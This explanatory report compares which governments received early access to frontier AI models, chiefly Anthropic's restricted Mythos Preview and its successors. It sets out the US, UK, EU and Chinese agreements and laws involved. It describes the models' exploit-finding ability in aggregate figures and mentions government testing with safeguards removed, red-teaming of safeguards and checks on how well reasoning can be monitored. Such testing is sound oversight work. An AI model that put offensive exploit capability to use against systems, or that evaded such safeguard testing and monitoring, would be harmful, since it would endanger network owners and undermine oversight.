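# Which governments get early access to frontier AI models

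## What early access is and who is involved

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes let a government test a new model, or brief its officials on what the model can do, before the public or other governments get it. The United States usually comes first and the United Kingdom second, while the European Union, other allies and most poorer countries wait longer or receive nothing. One launch that followed this order began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a rare ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Within a week the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had tried it and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The European Commission, the EU's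 executive, still had no access on 11 May, when its spokesman told reporters that it had been trying for weeks, as Schaefer reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a successor, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

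A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. A government has early access when it can use such a model, or receives confidential information about it, before the public or other governments do. The best-known kind is pre-release testing, in which a government body tests a model before the developer releases it.

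Mythos Preview was a restricted release, available only to organisations that Anthropic had approved. A government that is not on the list may have to wait for a model that banks and software companies already use every day, and it cannot count on a public release. The practice is older than the current disputes. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with chosen partners in the meantime, a precedent that the London defence think tank RUSI discusses in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

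### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model, not as a hacking tool. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute its cyber skills to general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by the morning.

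Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks of use, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that people choose for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic held the model back because the same skill can be used to fix a flaw or to break in through it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to carry out a whole attack. It could find a flaw, turn it into an exploit (a working method of attack) and join several exploits into a complete break-in. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers eventually. But they thought attackers might gain more in the short term if developers were careless, so they wanted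 defenders to start work before comparable models became common.

Anthropic itself chose to restrict the model's release. US law left it broadly free to release the model or not, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Anthropic said in the system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a new model, that its own safety policy did not require the restriction either.

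Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave other organisations access to the model. Anthropic named eleven partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, but Anthropic did not publish their names. Partners could use the model only for defence, which meant searching their own code and open-source code for flaws and staging test attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

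Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so their lead was longer than that date suggests. By early June, the first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

None of the named partners was a government body. At launch, Anthropic said only that it was in continuing discussions with US officials. In its system card, however, it thanked outside testers that included unnamed government organisations.

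### Why being early matters

A flaw in widely used software is present in every copy, in every country, until someone repairs it. Whoever finds it first can report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a patch, or can keep it secret and exploit it. A flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no patch exists for it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that the model had found. It took time to pass on the most serious reports because people first checked them by hand to avoid swamping the maintainers. Meanwhile, organisations with the model could search their own systems for flaws, while others had to wait for patches.

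Once a patch is released, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw it fixed, then attack any machine whose owner has not yet updated. This used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) timed Mythos Preview at the same work. Given 18 security patches for Firefox, the model built eight working exploits. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before the patched browser was released. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it built eight attacks that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. These trials cover only one step of a real attack, though it is the step that used to delay attackers longest. The attacker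 still has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the Firefox tests ran against only one component of the browser.

The weeks that the Commission spent asking are a long delay compared with these timings. It is harder to say how much harm such a delay does. Glasswing partners maintain software that European ministries also run, and when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone gets the fix. But no partner is likely to search a foreign government's own code, such as the software behind its tax office or health records. Early access also doesn't help much where repairs are slow. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often have to wait for a fixed maintenance date. RUSI warns that attention to frontier models may crowd out basic measures such as sound authentication and resistance to phishing.

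Some governments also carry out cyberattacks. US intelligence and defence agencies break into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and they stockpile exploits for future use, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that the model had huge potential for offensive work. She also expected officials to argue over each discovery, because a flaw in an adversary's network may well exist in American infrastructure too, and using it means leaving American systems unpatched for longer. For a government still waiting for access, the worry is that another state may already know about flaws in its systems and not want to report them.

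### The forms of access, from shallow to deep

"Access" covers arrangements that differ greatly in what a government learns from them. The most limited is a briefing. Before releasing Mythos Preview outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian federal networks, on what the model could do in cyberattack and defence. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings in the United Kingdom. After the launch, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had talks that gave it insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it, The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A briefing gives officials time to warn network operators and prepare for a wave of patches, but they hear only what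 the company chooses to tell them and cannot check it.

A written report gives governments methods and figures to examine, but it gives them a head start only if the developer sends it in advance or adds confidential material. The system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, and anyone could read it from the first day. A report also passes on any mistakes the developer made. Anthropic admitted in the card that it had discovered oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. Developers may also leave information out. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of unpatched flaws and instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that Anthropic already had the findings. They planned to publish the details no later than 135 days after Anthropic reported each flaw.

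With ordinary use, a government body runs the model itself, under the same safeguards as other users. It can set its own tasks and compare the model with rivals on equal terms. How much it learns depends heavily on its skill and budget. UK AISI had been building cyber tests since 2023, and in its simulated networks it let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Scores were still rising at that limit, so an institute with a smaller budget would have measured a lower score with the same model. Safeguards also make results harder to interpret, because when a model declines to write an exploit, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is unable to or has learned to refuse.

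Testing a model with its safeguards removed lets a government measure what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way around the safeguards. Developers keep internal versions for this purpose. Anthropic calls its own "helpful only" and used it in parts of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Removing safeguards can make a considerable difference. In trials by Xiao and colleagues, several models that Anthropic sells to the public also built exploits with safeguards off, though far fewer than Mythos Preview did.

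The deepest form of early access is testing with secret data. Only people with security clearance may be able to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon design is correct. An agency that keeps undisclosed exploits can check whether the model finds the same flaws unaided. This work needs a classified channel, an arrangement for testing or briefing in which participants need clearance and the results are secret. The government learns things that the developer could not find out alone, and other countries may not even know that the test took place.

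### Judging a model and using it for defence

A government may want access to a model to judge how dangerous it is or to protect its own systems with it. Public disputes often confuse these purposes, which have different requirements. A small expert team can assess the danger in some weeks, preferably with the model's safeguards off. Protecting systems requires the people who run them to keep using the model and make repairs. British ministers learned from UK AISI's tests how capable Mythos Preview was at attacking simulated networks, but those tests did not repair any British bank's systems.

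The Commission's early statements mixed the two kinds of access. On 11 May its spokesman said that access would help it both monitor the deployment of Mythos and deal with security concerns. He could not yet say whether the model would go to the regulator, the cybersecurity agency or another department, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic then offered the cybersecurity agency a place in Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). That offer was for defence, and it left open whether the regulator would ever get to assess the model. A report that the EU now had Mythos could therefore have been correct even if its regulator had no access.

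### The government bodies

The United States is the home government of Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning that the companies are based there and must obey its orders. Home-government bias is the tendency of a developer to inform or supply that government before, or instead of, others. Three American bodies matter most here:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. It was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and its work now centres on national security.
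- The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has uses for a model like Mythos in both attack and defence.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the federal agencies.

UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch, according to The Decoder. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, rates its overall capacity above CAISI's, The Next Web noted in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Developers take part in its testing voluntarily and can withdraw. In September 2026, Kelly relayed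 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from it (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access for evaluation, and to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its director described these powers to members of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Office has fewer people to use them, with 40 of its 140 staff working on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

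ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is based in Greece and helps EU institutions and member states protect their networks. It does not regulate AI developers. CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to computer security incidents, is also interested in these models for defense, because the flaws they find could expose banks, power grids and public records that a billion people rely on.

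## What agreements and laws entitle each government to see

A government has a right to see a model if the law lets it demand access and punish a refusal. Otherwise access is voluntary, even where the company has promised it in writing, because the company can change its mind without legal penalty. By that standard, most of the early access that the American and British governments get is voluntary. UK AISI, for example, has to rely on the developer's cooperation. The EU has much stronger rights, because its AI Office can fine a developer that withholds a model, but it can clearly use them only once a model is on the European market.

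### The Bletchley statement and Britain's memoranda

At the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments made an early attempt to set out who should test what. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing, and Britain, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria signed the summit's general declaration but were not in this group.

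The participants agreed that frontier models need testing before and after deployment, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. Each government accepted a growing role, under its own laws, in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in its country. It would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", where appropriate. Governments also planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. No company promised a specific government access to a specific model, and the statement contains no deadline or penalty.

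Read literally, this arrangement favours the home government. The US government would ensure that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are tested, and the UK government would have a comparable role only for models developed in Britain. Other governments could only hope to be told the results. The participants added that governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory, but gave them no means of obtaining a model. The UK government described the statement more positively in its press release, as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone.

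The companies were slow to provide this access. In April 2024 Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the British institute test models before release, and that Anthropic had launched its latest models in March without giving the institute early access. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

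The American company Anthropic gave Britain's AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's launch in June 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The British institute passed its results to its American counterpart, as the two had agreed that April to test models together. At the time, the American institute had not yet signed an agreement with any developer.

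Britain has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. Besides testing, they cover subjects such as investment in Britain and the use of AI in public services. On security, OpenAI agreed to a programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, and Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models and data for joint research. The memoranda are not legally binding, but officials can cite them when a company hesitates.

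### American agreements with developers

In October 2023, US President Biden ordered companies training very large models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. The order entitled the government to this information, but not to use of the models, and relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

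Access to the models themselves came through agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first between the US government and AI companies on testing. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

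OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed testing "at the national level" and added that the US needed to continue to lead, as quoted in SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. California's legislature was passing its own AI safety bill that same week, so Altman may have been expressing a preference for federal over state oversight rather than for the US government over foreign ones.

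CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements supported testing in classified environments.

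These terms go further than the Bletchley statement, but they are hard to assess because NIST described the agreements in press releases that leave out their clauses. Neither announcement gives a minimum testing period, defines a "major" model or mentions a penalty for a company that withholds one. The 2026 announcement, unlike the 2024 one, does not mention the British institute, though the renegotiated terms may still cover that partnership.

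CAISI's position has also become less certain. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A company's promise to give CAISI early access may therefore amount to a promise to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the same body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

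### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It required several departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for access to the strongest models, so developers can decline to take part.

The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of what it can do in cyberattack and defence. The director first consults the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer can ask for this decision while the model is under development. It can then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

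Under the order's text, the government's access comes before the restricted release to trusted partners, which is earlier than the 30 days before public release that news reports often describe. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, companies had early use of the model, and the only federal involvement Anthropic described in any detail was briefings for officials. The order also gives the federal government a say in choosing the trusted partners. It doesn't mention allies or foreign governments, either as partners or as parties to exclude.

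The 30-day period was a compromise between a May draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry, who had pushed for 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although the department's CAISI holds the testing agreements.

A company that declines faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. Under section 5(c), nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer could not sue under it if its review ran past the thirtieth day, and neither could an ally kept off the list of partners.

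Officials finished the framework by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. During the review, the government must store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which suggests the review is more a last check before launch than supervision during development.

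Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) raised the question in August, when the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed it as unresolved, along with whether the framework forbids developers to share models with foreign governments at all. Whether sharing is banned matters more to the UK and the EU than the length of the review, because a ban would stop even a willing developer from helping them, while a 30-day wait would be a modest handicap.

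The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government first released 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out, as the AI critic Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Around the start of November, it declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

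Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. One article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Another Just Security article called the voluntary design the order's main flaw because developers can refuse to take part. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, interprets this as an implicit threat to every developer that might refuse a request.

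The order gives the US government no right of access, and a company could lawfully stay out. But the government has other powers over these companies, and a source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A foreign regulator asking the same companies for voluntary access has much less to offer them or threaten them with.

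Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems, and Hawley renewed the call on the day of the executive order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration has preferred to rely on companies' promises. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents this as a continuation of self-regulation.

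The order also leaves a gap for models that a company trains but does not release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, points out that the best models are often known only to people inside the companies. A developer may show such a model to the government under the order, but the 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so it never starts if the company doesn't plan one.

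### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Its strictest rules concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends and months before release. It is the earliest information the Act guarantees. The Commission learns that a model is coming and why it qualifies, which helps with planning, but learns little about what the model can do.

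The developer must also keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay.

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must find another way to show it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

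Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its capabilities, the risks the company examined, its evaluation results, its safeguards, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report at once, so the Office may get the full report three weeks after customers get the model.

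Signatories may redact the report where national security laws that apply to them require it. For an American developer, those are mainly US laws. If a US agency classified the results of a test, the company might have to withhold them from the European regulator, and doing so would not breach the Code.

The Act also gives the Commission powers that no other instrument discussed so far contains:

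- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 only if the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It must first consult the board of member states. A developer that refuses access, ignores a demand or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

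The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It therefore had no enforcement powers when it negotiated over Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026.

It is doubtful that the AI Office's powers under the EU's AI Act apply to a model before release. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. In guidelines from July 2025, however, the Commission treated a model's life as starting with its main training run, and encouraged developers to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training. The Commission could argue that some duties, such as assessing risks, only make sense if they start before launch. But no article gives the Office a fixed period of exclusive access to a finished model, as the American order envisages. The safest reading is that the EU has a right to some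 information before release and a right to test afterwards.

A restricted release may not trigger the EU AI Act's duties. A developer places a model on the EU market when, in the course of its business, it first supplies the model there for distribution or use, even free of charge. A developer that supplies only American organisations has a good argument that it has not placed the model on the EU market. Giving access to a single European bank could trigger the full set of duties. The Act may therefore give a cautious developer a reason to exclude Europeans, including the governments seeking access.

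The powers are also only for regulation. The Act does not entitle ENISA or national cybersecurity agencies to use a model for defence, so Anthropic included ENISA in Project Glasswing voluntarily.

### China's filing rules

Chinese developers must give their government early access. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, anyone offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, applies this requirement to practically every public chatbot.

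In practice, the regulator requires developers to have their generative AI filing approved before public launch. The measures do not state a deadline for the filing, and older rules on algorithms allow ten working days after a service starts. A developer submits its assessment to the provincial office, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials review the file and try out the service before the national office decides. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

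A technical standard from early 2024 sets the criteria for the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a service could pass without anyone testing whether the model can break into a computer network.

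A company that launches without completing the process risks suspension of the service and penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Regulators can also require it to explain its training data and algorithms. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the mainland public, a gap they share with the American and European instruments. They also give Beijing no authority over an American developer that stays out of the Chinese market.

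The Chinese system has a limited effect on other governments' access because leading Chinese developers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Any government with enough computing power can test those models without permission, but only after publication.

### Rights and favours compared

The table lists only what governments may ask for under agreements and laws, because these texts don't show what governments received. The Bletchley participants endorsed testing before deployment, but several of the companies then released models without it. Anthropic later gave Britain a model that no law required it to share. In its analysis of the order and the export controls, RUSI describes access standards as fragmented and set by developers case by case, which fits this record better than any of the written terms do.

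| Government | Instrument | What it covers | When | If the developer refuses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, nine other countries and the EU | Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Testing in general, with results shared where appropriate | Before and after deployment | No penalty | Favour |
| UK | Memoranda with developers, 2025 | Technical information and joint research, with some access to models | No fixed time | No penalty | Favour |
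| US | CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Major new models, often with fewer safeguards | Before and after public release | No announced penalty | Favour |
| US | Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Closed models that the NSA director designates | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No penalty in the order | Favour, with other government powers in the background |
| EU | AI Act, notification | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing it will | Fine | Legal right |
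| EU | AI Act, information and evaluation | Documents, access to the model and source code | After the model is on the EU market; doubtful before | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Legal right |
| EU | Code of Practice | Model Report | By market launch, or up to 15 working days later | The company must show compliance another way | Voluntary route to meeting a legal duty |
| EU (ENISA) | Place in Project Glasswing | Use of Mythos for defence | When Anthropic agrees | No penalty | Favour |
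| China | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Security assessment, filing and a trial of the service | Before public launch, in practice | Suspension and other penalties | Legal right, for public services in mainland China |

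## What published test reports show about who tested which model

Evidence of what governments received comes from developers' system cards, government institutes' reports and officials' answers to journalists. According to these sources, Britain tested five of the six 2026 models in the table below before release, while the EU's confirmed access mostly came later. Less is known about American testing, because CAISI publishes little and developers do not always name the governments that test their models.

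### The record, model by model

In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the release date in the first column. For a restricted model, that is the day the developer announced it for approved organisations. "None known" means nobody has reported any access, and "unknown" means the published evidence is inconclusive.

| Model and release | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Other governments |
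|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | None known | No access before release | None known | None known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Received British results; no test of its own known | Before release | None known | None known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | Before release | Before release | None known | None known |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Before release | Before release | None known | None known |
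| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Briefed before release; testing unknown | Almost certainly before release; results on 13 April | No access by 11 May; none known since | Germany: talks but no test, April |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Before release | Before release; results on 30 April | Offered after release, by 11 May | Unknown |
| Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Unknown | Before release | After release, by 10 September | Unknown |
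| Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Reportedly before release | Reportedly no access before release | None known by 10 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Unknown | Before public release | By 10 September; exact date unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Unknown | Before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos, version not stated | – | – | – | India: after release, by 3 November 2026 |

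The 2024 rows do not show an American lead. Britain tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and months later the British and American institutes published joint reports on the upgraded version and on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release.

The GPT-5.5 system card gives the fullest account of both governments testing the same model. OpenAI reports that CAISI and UK AISI each received a version representative of the one it launched, plus another that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's experts used the second version when the first refused to help. They found only a marginal improvement over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at tasks such as finding flaws and choosing targets. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5's biological capabilities, while UK AISI tested its safeguards. The account doesn't show that the American government had better access than the British one, although one of them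 may have started testing earlier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 has several sections on work by UK AISI, which tested the model's cyber skills, its behaviour and how well people could monitor its reasoning. UK AISI also attacked the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of the same model. The card has no section on CAISI, but Anthropic also gave the safeguards to another, unnamed partner, so American testing is possible.

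Mythos 5.1 is the only model for which published evidence puts the United States ahead of Britain in early access. According to a Financial Times story relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic gave the model to similar American organisations before release but not to UK AISI, and has not explained why. Those organisations may include CAISI, but they could all be private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 is consistent with the story, since it credits METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and several private firms, but has no section on UK AISI. The Next Web repeated the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. That can be true only of recent years, since Anthropic launched Claude 3 without giving the institute early access.

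Days later, a British government spokesperson pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and launched the model in stages, giving it first to a limited set of organisations and promising it to paying users over the following days. The British test may therefore have come after some companies already had the model. Testing can also continue during a staged release, as when OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period.

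UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models before release had resumed by Mythos 5.2. In December 2026 the institute reported results from a pre-release version.

### How long governments waited

Waiting times for the Mythos models depend on which events one counts. The table below gives separate waiting times from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. Each sum adds the days left in the first month, the days in any full months between, and the days counted in the last month.

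| Body | Event | From 7 April | From 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Published test results, 13 April | 13 − 7 = 6 days | Does not apply |
| ENISA | Commission confirmed testing of Mythos 5, 10 September | 23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 156 days | 21 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 93 days |
| CERT-In | Ministry sources confirmed access, 3 November | 23 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 3 = 210 days | 21 + 31 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 3 = 147 days, if it received Mythos 5 |

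ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, went 156 days without a Mythos model after Anthropic announced that others were using one, and waited 93 days for the version it received. The 156-day figure is the better measure of exposure, because a flaw that Mythos Preview could find in April was just as dangerous to a European network whether or not Anthropic later replaced the model. The 93-day figure is fairer for comparing how quickly developers supply a new product.

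By that second measure, OpenAI was much faster. It published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September. On 10 September, the Commission's spokesman said ENISA had already received the model, The New Indian Express reported. ENISA therefore waited at most a week for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about three months for Mythos 5, which also comes from an American developer. Mythos 5.1 had been out for nine days by the time the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

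The Indian figure is less certain. Sources in the IT ministry said on 3 November that CERT-In had access and would start experimenting slowly, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). They did not say when access was granted or to which version. If CERT-In received Mythos 5.1, it waited at most 63 days after that model's release (29 + 31 + 3). The figures for ENISA and CERT-In are all upper limits, because access may have begun before officials confirmed it.

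Britain's six days are the time until UK AISI published its results, by which point it had finished testing. It almost certainly had the model before 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company gave a pre-release snapshot to unnamed outside partners for cyber tests. The reported results match UK AISI's. In both accounts, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and it failed on a simulated industrial system. The card's wording about "small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture" is also almost the same as wording that OpenAI attributes to UK AISI in its card for GPT-5.5.

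Measured by when each body first used a Mythos model, Britain therefore started before the public announcement. The gap between UK AISI and ENISA is then longer than the 150 days found by subtracting six from 156, unless ENISA began well before the Commission confirmed it. Britain probably started no more than about six weeks before the announcement, since Anthropic first made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement.

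### What Britain learned from testing Mythos Preview

UK AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a narrow skill, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

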